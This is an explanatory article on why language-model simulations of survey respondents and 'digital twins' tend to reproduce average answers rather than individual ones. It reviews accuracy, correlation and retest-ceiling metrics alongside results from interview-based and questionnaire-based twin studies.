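# Why language models simulate the average person rather than the individual

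## What it means to simulate one person

Researchers can simulate a person by having a large language model, a program trained on text, answer survey questions or make choices in an experiment in place of a human participant. The researcher writes a description of a person, puts it in the model's prompt with a question, and records the reply as if the person had given it. A model used this way is called a simulator. The description is called the persona, and it can be anything from a line of demographic facts to the transcript of a two-hour interview.

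Conventional surveys are slow and expensive, and some groups, such as senior decision-makers, are especially hard to reach (Kinzinger and Hartmann 2026, *Synthetic Personalities*). Social scientists would like to try out experiments on simulated people before paying real ones. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues 2024) also suggests using simulations to develop policies and products, and to guess how a sudden shock would affect people before any human data exist. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas 2026) describes focus groups in which political campaigns would question hundreds or thousands of invented voters. Other proposals involve simulating a single person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues 2025) mentions agents that would negotiate, work or even date on a user's behalf. Simile,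 a company that sells simulations of this kind, raised $100 million in February 2026.

These uses have different requirements. A pollster wants a population's average answer, while an agent that negotiates for one user has to represent that user accurately, including where the user differs from other people. Language models often come close to the typical answer to a question but reveal little about how a particular person's answer differs from it, and the usual ways of scoring a simulator can hide this weakness.

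### From silicon samples to digital twins

People could predict populations long before they could predict individuals. John Graunt's 1662 tables of London deaths rested on the observation that deaths are orderly in aggregate, though single deaths are unpredictable. In 1835 Adolphe Quetelet named the centre of a population's measurements the average man. Dahiya (2026) traces today's difficulty in simulating individuals to this history in *Mind the Gaps*, a paper from a company that builds audience simulations.

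The first language-model simulators were also meant to simulate groups. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) created different participants by changing the surname and title (Mr, Ms, Mx) in a prompt, then compared the pooled results with those of classic experiments. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) introduced the silicon sample, a set of simulated respondents used in place of a human survey sample.

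GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) based on the tokens before it. For example, "home" is more likely than "bananas" after "Can you come", but less likely after "Can you eat". Argyle and colleagues used these probabilities to simulate individual voters. For each of a set of real respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running political survey, they wrote a short first-person backstory from the person's race, gender, age, ideology, party and a few other attributes. They then had the model complete a sentence that began "In 2016, I voted for". They counted a Republican vote if the model assigned the Republican candidate's name a probability above one half.

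The backstories also dealt with a sampling problem. The people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of voters, so a model's unprompted output reflects the wrong mixture of people. Argyle and colleagues split the overall vote into two factors:

P(vote) = sum over backstories of P(vote | backstory) × P(backstory)

The survey provides the share of each kind of person in the population, so the model only has to predict how someone with a given backstory is likely to vote.

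This worked well for the electorate as a whole. The average simulated probability of voting for Donald Trump in 2016 was 0.432, against 0.477 among the human respondents. Simulated and reported votes matched for 87% of individual respondents that year. But the backstory included the person's party, and agreement varied with how well party predicted the vote. It was 97% among strong partisans. Among pure independents it was 62% in 2016 and 53% in 2020, little better than chance. Argyle and colleagues wrote that their approach does not imply that a model can simulate a specific individual, and they did not evaluate individual-level correspondence in their broader study of survey answers.

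The GPT-3 of that period was a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. A base model continues whatever document it receives, so a first-person backstory tends to produce an answer that fits it. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model, largely by rewarding replies that people rate highly or that pass some check. Most later simulators run on post-trained models, and Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* that an assistant's positivity and subservience make its behaviour less typical of humans.

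As models became able to read longer prompts, researchers began simulating particular people. A digital twin is a simulator that receives rich data from one real person and has to answer as that person. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans about 500 questions each over four waves and released the answers for building twins. Park and colleagues used interviews and surveys to build one simulation for each of 1,052 people. The first version of their study became known for the claim that these simulations reproduced participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

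Kinzinger and Hartmann point out that a researcher can later combine twins into any group, such as young renters or lapsed customers, but cannot split a simulated group into its members. This flexibility explains much of the appeal of twins, but it depends on each twin carrying information about its own person.

### Three levels of fidelity

Whether a twin does so depends on what one compares. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, start by splitting every answer in two. The item mean is the average human answer to a question, and the deviation is the distance of one person's answer from that average:

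answer = item mean + deviation

Suppose five people rate a proposal on a scale from 1 to 7 and answer 3, 4, 4, 5 and 4. The item mean is 4, so their deviations from it are −1, 0, 0, +1 and 0. These deviations are all that distinguishes the five people on this question.

A simulator can match the human data at three levels. Item-mean fidelity requires the average prediction to equal the average answer, here 4. Distributional fidelity requires the predictions to have the same spread and shape as the answers, here one 3, three 4s and one 5. Individual fidelity requires each person's predicted deviation to match that person's real deviation, so the simulator must predict 3 for the first person and 5 for the fourth.

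Ahn and colleagues separate the levels by shuffling predictions. Randomly reassigning a perfect set of predictions among the five people might give 4, 3, 4, 4, 5. The average is still 4 and the histogram is unchanged, but the least and most enthusiastic people now both have middling predictions. Because shuffling preserves the first two levels and destroys the third, a match in averages or histograms, however close, is not evidence that a simulator can tell people apart.

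Many published studies have not run that test. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that used simulated answers. By their criteria, 35 checked only item means, 11 checked distributions, and 6 compared predictions with each participant's own answers over several questions. None of those six reported how well the item mean alone would have scored.

The lower levels are enough for some purposes. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) recommends synthetic respondents for tasks such as pretesting question wording or comparing broad population segments, but warns against treating success at these tasks as validation of person-level twins. Simulations can also fail at the first level. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a Pew Research Center report, Smith (2026) found that surveys of digital twins estimated American public opinion poorly, with especially large errors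 for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

### Accuracy and correlation across people

Studies of twins mostly report one of two scores, and the two can point in opposite directions. The first is accuracy, which Toubia and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both compute as

accuracy = 1 − (average absolute gap between prediction and answer) ÷ (length of the scale)

A scale from 1 to 7 has a length of 6, so a prediction of 6 for someone who answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The second score is correlation across people, which is calculated separately for each question and measures whether respondents with higher predictions also gave higher answers. A value of 1 means a perfect positive linear relation between predictions and answers, and 0 means no linear relation.

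The table applies both scores to the five people who answered 3, 4, 4, 5 and 4.

| Predictions | Average prediction | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 0.93 | undefined, since the predictions never vary |
| 5, 6, 6, 7, 6 | 6 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 4, 3, 4, 4, 5 (shuffled) | 4 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 3, 4, 4, 5, 4 (perfect) | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Predicting 4 for everyone is wrong by one point for two people and right for the other three. The average gap is 0.4, so accuracy is 1 − 0.4/6, or 0.93, an excellent score even though the prediction does not distinguish between any of them. The predictions in the second row put all five people in the right order, but each is two points too high, which lowers accuracy to 0.67. Numbers drawn at random from 1 to 7 would score about 0.70 on average for the same people, so by accuracy alone the simulator with the perfect ranking does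 worse than chance.

The predictions in the shuffled row have exactly the right spread, yet they score below the flat row of 4s. Varying the predictions lowers accuracy unless the variation matches the right people, so a simulator with little information about individuals scores best by predicting answers near the middle. Simulated answers are under-dispersed when they vary less than human answers, and a high accuracy score doesn't rule this out.

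Tests of LLM digital twins show the same split between accuracy and correlation. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. A demographic persona might predict 3 for both, and a full persona 3 and 5. Both personas miss each person's rating by one point, but only the full persona puts the two people in the right order. In their data on that question, the full persona raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. Twins can also give identical answers, as in the flat row of the table. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) found that twins facing the Allais problem, a classic choice between lotteries, all gave the same answer within each version of the question, so no correlation could be computed.

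Which score matters depends on how the predictions will be used. A researcher can use the second row of the table as it stands to find out which customers will pay more, but would have to correct its two-point error before using it to predict the level of an answer, such as how much a customer will pay. Correlation across people can matter even to a researcher who cares only about averages. Such a researcher can save money by surveying fewer humans and using twins' predictions to make the estimate more precise, but the gain depends on how well the twins predict who will deviate from the average. Wang and colleagues put the largest possible reduction in the estimate's variance at the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.10 reduces the variance by at most 1%, even if the twins' average looks plausible.

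Some studies instead report a correlation across questions for one person, which is easy to misread. For example, suppose the mean answers to five questions are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Ann answers 3, 2, 5, 4 and 7, and Ben answers 1, 4, 3, 6 and 5, so they are on opposite sides of the mean on every question. If a model predicts the mean answers for both of them, the correlation between its predictions and their actual answers is 0.82 for each person. The correlation is high because some questions draw higher answers from nearly everybody, and the question means alone fully capture that pattern.

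Ahn and colleagues ran this comparison on the twins that Peng and colleagues built. Across questions, the twins' predictions had an average correlation of 0.350 with participants' answers. The average answer of all the other participants, which uses no information about the person, had a correlation of 0.415. The personality results of Park and colleagues show a similar pattern. Simulations built from demographics alone correlated 0.73 with participants' scores on the Big Five, the standard set of five personality traits, but their average error, 0.65 points on a five-point scale, was the same as from assigning everyone the sample mean.

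Psychologists encountered this problem long before language models existed, when studying how accurately people judge one another's characters. Most people resemble the average person, so a judge who knows only what people are generally like will seem to know the individual. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* calls this normative accuracy and uses distinctive accuracy for knowledge of how a person differs from the average. *The impostor phenomenon in the eye of knowledgeable others* reports that agreement between mothers' ratings and their children's self-ratings fell from 0.47 to 0.29 once the researchers removed the typical profile, while agreement for friends fell from 0.41 to 0.23. Humans also have limited knowledge of what is specific to a person, so perfection may be too high a standard for a simulator.

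### The retest ceiling

People do not always answer the same question the same way. Someone who answers 5 today may answer 4 next month without having changed their mind. Toubia and colleagues asked participants 88 questions a second time and found that they reproduced their earlier answers with an average accuracy of 81.72%. Park and colleagues found that participants' answers on the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes, exactly matched their answers from two weeks earlier 79.5% of the time.

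A simulator can't fairly be expected to predict a person's answers better than the consistency of their views allows, so many studies divide its accuracy by the accuracy of the retest. The 85% reported by Park and colleagues is a ratio of this kind, called retest-relative accuracy. The ratio adjusts for people's inconsistency, but not for the accuracy a simulator can reach without any information about the individual. In the same General Social Survey data, choosing the sample's most common answer to each question for every participant matches 59.3% of answers. Dividing that by the retest accuracy of 79.5% gives a retest-relative accuracy of about 75%.

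Retest accuracy is also not quite a ceiling. If a person's settled view is 4, but their mood on the day makes them answer 3, 4 or 5 with equal chance, two of their answers will differ by 0.89 points on average. A predictor that always returns 4 will miss by only 0.67 points on average. It beats the person's own earlier answer because that answer was also affected by mood.

For correlation across people the limit is strict. Treat each deviation as the sum of a stable part, which would recur if one asked again, and noise, which would not. If the noise is unrelated to anything a predictor can use, the best possible predictor is the stable part itself. The square of its correlation with the answers equals the stable share of the variance:

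highest possible r² = variance of stable part ÷ (variance of stable part + variance of noise)

If the noise on the two occasions is independent and equally large, the correlation between people's first and second answers to a question equals the stable share of the variance in their deviations from the average answer. A retest correlation of 0.64 means that no predictor, human or machine, can explain more than 64% of that variance or correlate with the deviations above 0.8. Whether a simulator's low correlation is a poor result depends on this ceiling. A correlation of 0.2 is close to the best possible if the ceiling is 0.25, but far below it if the ceiling is 0.8. Ahn and colleagues estimate the stable share at 61% in the Twin-2K-500 data, which implies a ceiling of about 0.78.

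### Answers, reasons and ways of reasoning

All of these scores measure answers, but one might also want to simulate a person's reasons and way of reasoning. For example, three neighbours each rate a planned bus lane at 3 out of 7. Two run shops and worry about parking, while the third doubts that the city will keep cars out of the lane. The city then announces a new car park. One shopkeeper moves up to 5, but the other stays at 3 because he doesn't trust official promises until something is built. The third neighbour also stays at 3, because parking was never the objection. The two shopkeepers have the same worry but differ in their way of reasoning, which is how they get from evidence to a position.

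A twin that predicted 3 for all three neighbours would have earned a perfect score before the announcement, but that score would not have shown how well it could predict their answers afterwards. Predicting the change requires moving from a typical reasoner to a particular one. HugAgent, a benchmark of how individual people revise their beliefs, calls this step "average-to-individual".

Simulators can also reach a correct answer without reproducing how the person thinks. Park and colleagues describe a survey question on whether the respondent has a supervisor at work. If a participant mentioned being enrolled in school, the model can infer that a full-time student probably has no job and therefore no supervisor. This inference is sound, and it is enough for a factual question. But for a question about abortion or immigration, the same kind of inference produces the usual position among people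 with the participant's background, regardless of the participant's own reasons.

Anthis and colleagues use the term alienness for the general problem of output that matches human behaviour on the surface but comes from mechanisms unlike human ones. Their clearest example is from arithmetic, where researchers found that a very small language model added numbers using trigonometric identities. An alien mechanism is acceptable in a poll on a familiar question as long as the totals are right. It is riskier in a test of a policy that nobody has lived under, because there are no past answers to imitate and the prediction is only as good as the process behind it. When Anthis and colleagues surveyed the field in mid-2025, they found only three studies of this problem, all on Big Five personality traits, in which models reproduced the broad patterns but failed on the individual items.

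## Interview-based simulations of 1,000 people

The strongest evidence that a language model can closely simulate a particular person is the study by Park and colleagues. They first posted it in 2024 as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. In that version, simulations based on two-hour interviews reached 85% retest-relative accuracy, while simulations with only demographic facts reached about 70%. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) and *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) both still cited the 85% figure in November 2026. Park and colleagues have since rebuilt the simulations with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, corrected several errors in their code and added new comparisons. In the revised results, interviews still improve predictions of survey answers a good deal, but they don't improve predictions of how people play economic games.

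### Interviews, surveys and a retest

The survey firm Bovitz recruited the participants from an online panel. It used quotas to roughly match American adults on age, gender, race, region, education and party, though people without a high school diploma made up only 2.3% of the sample, against a target of 10.6%. By Bovitz's count, 1,458 people finished the first session, and the main analysis covers only the 1,052 who also finished the second. The people who dropped out were about four percentage points harder to predict, but richer personas improved predictions almost as much for them as for the others.

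Participants first talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which read its questions aloud and transcribed the replies. Park and colleagues took the script from the American Voices Project, an existing interview study, so that they wouldn't tailor the questions to the answers they planned to predict. The script starts with the participant's life story, then covers family, work, health, money, religion, race and politics.

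After each of the participant's replies, GPT-4o either moved on to the next of the 99 scripted questions or wrote a follow-up. For example, a participant who remembered enjoying nature as a child in New Hampshire might be asked about favourite trails there. The prompt for each follow-up contained short notes on the participant and the last 5,000 characters of the transcript. On average, an interview had 82 follow-up questions and the participant spoke about 6,500 words.

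Participants then completed the core of the General Social Survey (177 multiple-choice questions and six numerical ones), a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, and five economic games played for real money. In the dictator game, for instance, a player decides how much of $5 to give to another participant. They also took part in five published experiments. In one, people read about a nursing home employee who switched patients' medications, either on purpose or by accident, and then chose whether to spend their time on assigning blame or on something else. Two weeks later, participants repeated everything except the interview.

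### Five personas for each participant

The main simulations involve no training on the participants. Park and colleagues put a persona in the prompt, added up to four questions, and instructed Claude Opus 5.5 to predict how this person had answered. They compared five personas:

- a demographic description with the person's ideology, party, race, gender and age
- a short paragraph in which participants described themselves as they might to a stranger
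- the person's answers to other survey questions
- the interview transcript
- the survey answers and the transcript together

Personas that included survey answers always left out the answer to the question being predicted. For Big Five questions, they left out every item measuring the same trait.

The 2024 version used a more elaborate prompt. GPT-4o first wrote notes on each transcript in the role of a psychologist, a behavioural economist, a political scientist and a demographer. For each survey question, it selected the most relevant expert's notes, described the kind of person who would choose each option, and reasoned step by step to a prediction. Park and colleagues dropped the expert notes for Opus 5.5 because they didn't affect its performance. Step-by-step reasoning didn't raise its accuracy either.

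### What richer personas improved

In this study, accuracy on the General Social Survey (GSS) is the share of predictions that exactly match the participant's answer. The table's other two columns give average errors, so lower is better. "Typical answer" means predicting the sample's most common answer, or its average, for everyone.

| Source of the prediction | GSS accuracy | Big Five error (1–5 scale) | Game error (0–1 scale) |
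|---|---|---|---|
| Typical answer | 59.3% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Self-description | 59.7% | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Survey answers and interview | 72.8% | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| The participant's own retest | 79.5% | 0.30 | 0.21 |

On the GSS, simulations based on demographics or self-descriptions are barely more accurate than guessing the typical answer. An interview adds about nine points to the demographic result, and the combined persona adds about twelve. To test whether these gains reflect the individual, Park and colleagues also ran the model with an empty persona for 200 participants to get its default answers. Demographic simulations matched these defaults on 75% of questions and the actual person on only 61%. Simulations using the combined persona matched the defaults on 64% and the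 person on 73%.

Interview and survey personas were about equally accurate overall, but interviews were 4.4 points better on facts and behaviours, while surveys were better on attitudes, for example by 3.2 points on gender, sexuality and family. The survey persona also benefited from including answers to closely related questions, such as someone's view of sex between young teenagers when the model had to predict their view of premarital sex. In an earlier test with GPT-4o on 100 participants, removing the whole block of related questions lowered the survey persona's accuracy from 64.3% to 60.2%, while the interview persona scored 64.0%. This dependence on related questions may be one reason why Peng and colleagues found much weaker results when they tested questionnaire-based twins on new studies.

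Most of the benefit remains without the full transcript. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Accuracy was 68.7% with a bullet-point summary, which keeps the facts but loses the participant's way of speaking.

They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, a model with publicly available weights, on other participants' answers to the same questions. It reached 75.2% with interviews and survey answers in the prompt, but only 62.2% when the prompt had demographics instead. Even a model that has learned how a population answers these exact questions needs detailed information about a person to predict that person's answers.

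### Games and experiments

Richer personas didn't improve predictions of the economic games, and no prompted simulation was clearly better than predicting the average choice. For the interview persona, correlation across people averaged only 0.11 over the five games, compared with 0.44 for the participants' own retest, so the simulations barely identified the more generous or cooperative players. The transcripts rarely indicated how someone would play. Opus 5.5 searched 200 of them and found a basis for inferring a person's choice in 5.5% of cases. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how those values affect behaviour when money or reputation is at stake.

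This result limits how far the survey scores generalise. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) distinguishes matching a person's questionnaire answers from passing as that person over a long period with someone who knows them well. The GSS and Big Five results are evidence of the first.

For the experiments, Park and colleagues compared effect sizes, measured as the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of answers within the groups. In the nursing home experiment, learning that the switch was deliberate had an effect of 0.41 among humans, 0.81 in the combined simulations and 2.52 in the demographic ones. Across the five experiments, the combined simulations overstated effects by a median factor of 4.9, and the demographic ones by 8.2. Richer personas therefore reduce the exaggeration, but most of it remains. Excluding one experiment in which humans showed almost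 no effect, a researcher who used the interview simulations to plan these experiments would recruit 3 to 20 people per condition, while the real effects require 21 to 145.

The combined simulations distinguished larger effects from smaller ones, with a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and human effect sizes. But with only five experiments, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.22 to 0.99. The 2024 version reported a correlation of 0.98 for the GPT-4o interview simulations. That fell to 0.68 after Park and colleagues corrected the effect size of the nursing home experiment, which their script had inflated about 23-fold.

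### Differences between groups

A simulator can be accurate on average and still predict some groups poorly. Park and colleagues measured the gap in accuracy between the best-predicted and worst-predicted groups. With GPT-4o, demographic simulations matched 62.9% of GSS answers from extremely liberal participants but only 48.9% from conservatives, a gap of 14.0 points. Interviews reduced the gap to 8.6 points.

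With Opus 5.5, the accuracy gap between ideological groups was already down to 7.9 points with the demographic persona. The interview persona's gap of 6.9 points was not significantly smaller, but survey answers reduced the gap to 4.5 points and the combined persona reduced it to 5.2. Participants' own retest accuracy also differed by 5.2 points between ideological groups, so some of the remaining gap may come from differences in how consistently each group answers.

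Interviews don't reduce every gap in accuracy. The gap between racial groups doubled from 1.8 points in simulations based on demographics to 3.6 in those based on interviews, close to the 3.7 points in the participants' own retest. The demographic simulations look fairer here mainly because they are almost equally inaccurate for everyone. Gaps by gender stayed below one point throughout.

### GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5

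Replacing GPT-4o with Opus 5.5 raised GSS accuracy by 4.1 points on average across the five personas. Accuracy rose from 65.6% to 69.4% with the interview persona and from 56.2% to 60.4% with the demographic persona. The gain was about the same whether the model received a few demographic facts or hours of self-report, so it can't come mainly from better use of interviews.

Much of the newer model's improvement seems to come from more consistent answers. When Park and colleagues ran the interview simulations twice, GPT-4o repeated its GSS answer 79% of the time and Opus 5.5 96%. On questions with ordered answers, the correlation across people was 0.51 for GPT-4o and 0.57 for Opus 5.5. After a correction for noise in both the human and the simulated answers, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.66. By this measure, the newer model was hardly better at predicting how people differ from one another.

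Opus 5.5 also made under-dispersion worse. Its demographic simulations had only 70% of the spread of human GSS answers, compared with 94% for GPT-4o. The combined persona raised this to 87%, slightly below GPT-4o's 91%. Interview simulations exaggerated experimental effects by a median factor of 5.2 with Opus 5.5, compared with 3.3 with GPT-4o.

A smaller comparison suggests that better models alone may not close the remaining gap. Park and colleagues gave interviews with 50 participants to a series of OpenAI models. Accuracy rose by five points from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Sol, which reached 70%. Opus 5.5 also reached 70% for these participants, whose own retest accuracy was 80%.

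### Why interviews help

Some of the advantage could be trivial. If the interviewer asks whether you own your home and the survey later asks the same thing, the model only has to copy the answer. To prevent this, Park and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to compare all 54,694 pairs of a GSS question and an interview question, and people checked every match. They found 24 GSS questions with a near-duplicate in the interview. A manual review of uncertain cases added two, and an independent coder who read 500 pairs found one more.

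They removed all 27 duplicate questions, which left 150 for the main results. Including the duplicates would have raised the interview persona's accuracy from 69.4% to 72.4%. On the remaining 150 questions, its retest-relative accuracy is 83% with GPT-4o and 88% with Opus 5.5.

The screen compares questions, so it doesn't remove answers that participants volunteered elsewhere. For example, someone who says they are too disabled to work while talking about their health has also answered a later question about employment. Park and colleagues call this direct retrieval and consider it a strength of open-ended interviews. Their second mechanism is inference, which ranges from near-certain to speculative. A participant who distrusts banks and prefers credit unions probably has little confidence in banks. But the model also inferred a participant's view on the death penalty from their statement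 that they were very liberal on almost everything, an inference that would be wrong for a liberal who supports the death penalty.

To find out how common these mechanisms are, Park and colleagues had Opus 5.5 check the transcripts of 200 participants against the 150 questions. The transcripts stated the answer outright for 10.5% of a person's questions, and either stated or implied it for 41.4%. Coverage was 70% for facts and behaviours, but 26% for political attitudes and 24% for social and moral ones. This fits the results, where interviews did best on facts and survey answers did best on attitudes.

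Retrieval and inference don't explain all of the interview persona's advantage. On questions whose answers the transcript neither contained nor clearly implied, it was still five points more accurate than a persona based on demographics. Park and colleagues conclude that some other mechanism, which they haven't yet identified, is involved. Alternatively, the labels may be incomplete, because the model could be using weak clues that it doesn't list when asked for a supporting passage.

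### How much of the 85% is about the person

The typical answer alone has a retest-relative accuracy of about 75%, which is more than the 71% of the GPT-4o demographic simulations. A more informative calculation asks how far a simulator gets from the typical answer towards the retest:

share of the distance = (simulator − typical answer) ÷ (retest − typical answer)

The original GPT-4o interview simulations covered (65.6 − 59.3) ÷ (79.5 − 59.3), or 31%, of this distance, which is much less than "85% as accurate" suggests. Opus 5.5 covers 50% with the interview and 67% with the combined persona, the best prompted version.

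The revision addresses this problem by reporting raw accuracy alongside the typical answer and the retest. Park and colleagues also point out that the comparison favours the typical answer in one respect, because a researcher can only know the most common answer to a question after people have answered it. Conventional machine learning has the same advantage. Decision trees that used people's demographics and other survey answers reached 72.6%, about the same as the combined persona, but they had to learn from roughly 840 other participants' answers to each question. With 200 participants' answers, they reached 69.8%, about as accurate as the interview-based simulations. The simulations are therefore most useful for questions that nobody has asked yet.

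If a survey has already asked the question, its results are a better guide to the population than a prompted simulation. The distribution of answers in the public 2022 GSS was closer to the participants' than that of any prompted simulation. But using the survey's most common answers to predict individuals was only 56.3% accurate on the 132 questions available for comparison, while the combined persona was 71.8% accurate.

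The headline Big Five correlation of 0.86 for the combined persona is calculated within each person, across the five traits, so matching the typical profile raises it. For the interview persona, this within-person correlation is 0.83, but the correlation across people on each trait averages only 0.56, compared with 0.86 for the retest.

The revision adds correlations across people for the GSS, which are the study's best evidence of individual fidelity. Park and colleagues computed them with a method that treats each multiple-choice answer as a rough reading of an underlying continuous attitude. On questions with ordered answers, the combined persona's correlation was 0.64, and participants' retest correlation was 0.76. By the formula for the retest ceiling, a perfect predictor could therefore reach about 0.87. The simulations thus capture much of the stable difference between people on these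 questions.

### What outsiders can check

Participants talked about arrests, illness and debt, and such interviews are hard to anonymise. Park and colleagues have not released the transcripts or the simulations built on them. They have published the survey instruments, the aggregate results and their code, including the AI interviewer. Academic researchers can also apply for participants' de-identified answers, every simulated answer and the scores for each person.

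Outsiders can use these data to recompute the accuracy figures, add other baselines and calculate correlations across people. Such checks matter because the original code contained errors. For most GSS questions, it scored answers against the options of a different question when calculating correlations, and it replaced unreadable predictions with the participant's own answer. After the correction, the GPT-4o interview simulations' correlation with participants' GSS answers fell from 0.74 to 0.61. But without the transcripts, outsiders can't give the same interviews to another model or check how often a transcript already contained the answer.

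Preregistration offers some protection against selective reporting. Before nearly all of the data collection, Park and colleagues registered the prediction that interviews would beat demographics and self-descriptions. The prediction held for the GSS and for average error on the Big Five, but failed for the games. They did not preregister the survey and combined personas, the fine-tuned models or the measures of spread. Three of the authors cofounded Simile, the simulation company, and a fourth holds equity in it, although the team designed the study, collected the data and ran the first analyses before Simile was founded.

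An independent team could use the published interviewer to collect new interviews and test the method from scratch. It could also use interviews that are already public, as *InterviewSim* (2026) does. *InterviewSim* tests simulations against parts of the interviews withheld from the model. Because the interviews are public, other researchers can read both the source material and the person's real replies.

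## Nineteen new studies of digital twins

Questionnaire answers are easier to share than interviews about arrests and debts, which are too revealing to publish. Toubia and colleagues created the Twin-2K-500 dataset so that anyone could build digital twins and check them against the real people. In early 2025 they surveyed a sample of Americans, representative by age, sex and ethnicity, through the online panel Prolific. Of the 2,509 people who finished the first wave, 2,058 finished all four waves. On average they spent nearly two and a half hours on the questions, and each earned $37.

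Participants answered 500 questions over the first three waves. Personality tests supplied 279 of these, covering traits from extraversion to thriftiness as well as anxiety and depression. Another 85 tested cognitive abilities such as numeracy and logic, 34 measured economic preferences such as patience and trust, and 14 covered demographics. The rest were 48 questions from classic experiments on biases in judgement and 40 decisions about whether to buy a product at a given price.

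For their first test, Toubia and colleagues held back these 88 questions and gave GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, each person's other answers. The fourth wave repeated the 88 questions as a retest. The twins reached 71.72% accuracy, about 88% of the 81.72% that participants themselves reached on the retest. But random guessing scored 59.17%, so the twins covered only a little more than half the distance from guessing to the retest. Other models, persona formats and prompts produced accuracies between 67.9% and 71.9%.

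The twins were less successful at reproducing experimental effects. In ten experiments that compared separate groups of people, the human participants showed the textbook effect both times they were tested, but the twins reproduced only five of the ten. One such effect is anchoring, in which people who first consider a high number usually give higher estimates afterwards. The twins didn't show it when asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, because 98.8% of them gave the correct answer, 54, compared with only about 10% of humans. In another scenario, a vaccine with a 5% chance of killing the patient protects against a flu with a 10% chance of doing so. About 45% of humans refused the vaccine, but only 4% of twins did.

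These first results don't show that a model can predict how people would behave in a new situation, because textbooks and papers have described the classic experiments many times and the model may already know the published results. Comparing the twins with the retest and with random guessing also doesn't show how much of their accuracy came from the 400 or so answers in the persona.

### New questions for the same people

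To address both problems, Peng and colleagues ran 19 preregistered studies on the same panel between April and June 2025. The topics included misinformation, hiring algorithms, luxury goods, online privacy, political donations and creativity. Some studies replicated published experiments, while others were unpublished or new. Together they measured 164 outcomes, such as a person's willingness to share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

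*Science Advances* published the results in 2026, and Gupta (2026) covered them for *Science News* on 3 September in *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research*. The studies had 1,784 unique participants, according to the journal's press release, which appears in Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*. A 2025 version presented the same main figures as evidence of both promise and limits. The published abstract, reposted by The Living Library, is more negative and cautions against premature deployment.

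Peng and colleagues built each twin from a text record of every question the person was asked, the available options and the chosen answer. Each record was about 128,000 characters long, or roughly 30,000 tokens. One describes a woman in the Midwest, aged 30 to 49, who strongly disagrees that she is talkative and would buy a large bottle of laundry detergent for $5.98.

The prompt instructs GPT-4.1 to answer a new survey as this person would, to stay consistent with her earlier answers, and to allow for human cognitive limitations, uncertainty and biases. The new survey follows, with blanks in place of the answers. The twin gets the same version of each question that the human participant saw. The model fills in all the blanks, and the software repeats the request if an answer is missing or out of range.

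### Full, demographic and empty personas

Peng and colleagues then ran the same studies with less information in the prompt. The demographic persona includes just the first 14 questions of the full persona. The empty persona contains only a placeholder, so the model gives its default answer. They also drew answers at random from each scale as a fourth comparison.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
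|---|---|---|
| Full persona | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic persona | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Empty persona | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

On a seven-point scale, an accuracy of 0.748 corresponds to an average error of 1.51 points. With the empty persona the average error is 1.60 points, so 500 answers about a person reduce it by less than a tenth of a point. The default answers alone achieve 88% of the twins' improvement over random guessing. The difference in accuracy between the full and demographic personas is not statistically significant.

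The full persona helps distinguish people from one another. The twins' answers correlated positively with human answers on 157 of the 164 outcomes, and the average correlation was clearly higher than for twins given only demographics. The average was still low, at 0.197, which corresponds to about 4% of the variance in people's answers.

Some of the twins' correlation of 0.197 may come from differences in the questions rather than from information about the individual. On half of the outcomes, different participants saw different versions of a question, for instance because they were in different conditions of an experiment, and their twins saw the same versions. If a change of wording moves human answers and the model's default answers in the same direction, the two will correlate. Even an empty persona, which contains nothing about the individual, can therefore have a correlation above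 zero.

The largest contrast that Peng and colleagues highlight between the two scores is in the "lack of control" ratings, where the full persona raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but barely changed accuracy. The ratings come from a study in which people first wrote about an event in their lives, and some had to choose one they had been unable to control. Most people gave similar ratings on the seven-point scale, so the demographic predictions were already off by only 0.65 points on average, which left little room for improvement. The full persona reduced the average error to 0.56 points, but it greatly improved predictions of who felt more or less in control than others, plausibly because it included many questions on anxiety and depression. The full persona helped much less on most other outcomes.

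In the privacy study, humans and twins as groups ranked different kinds of online advertising similarly by how much they violated privacy, but a person's own ratings were almost uncorrelated with their twin's. A company could have used the twins to learn which practices people object to most, but the twins would have been almost useless for predicting which customers would object.

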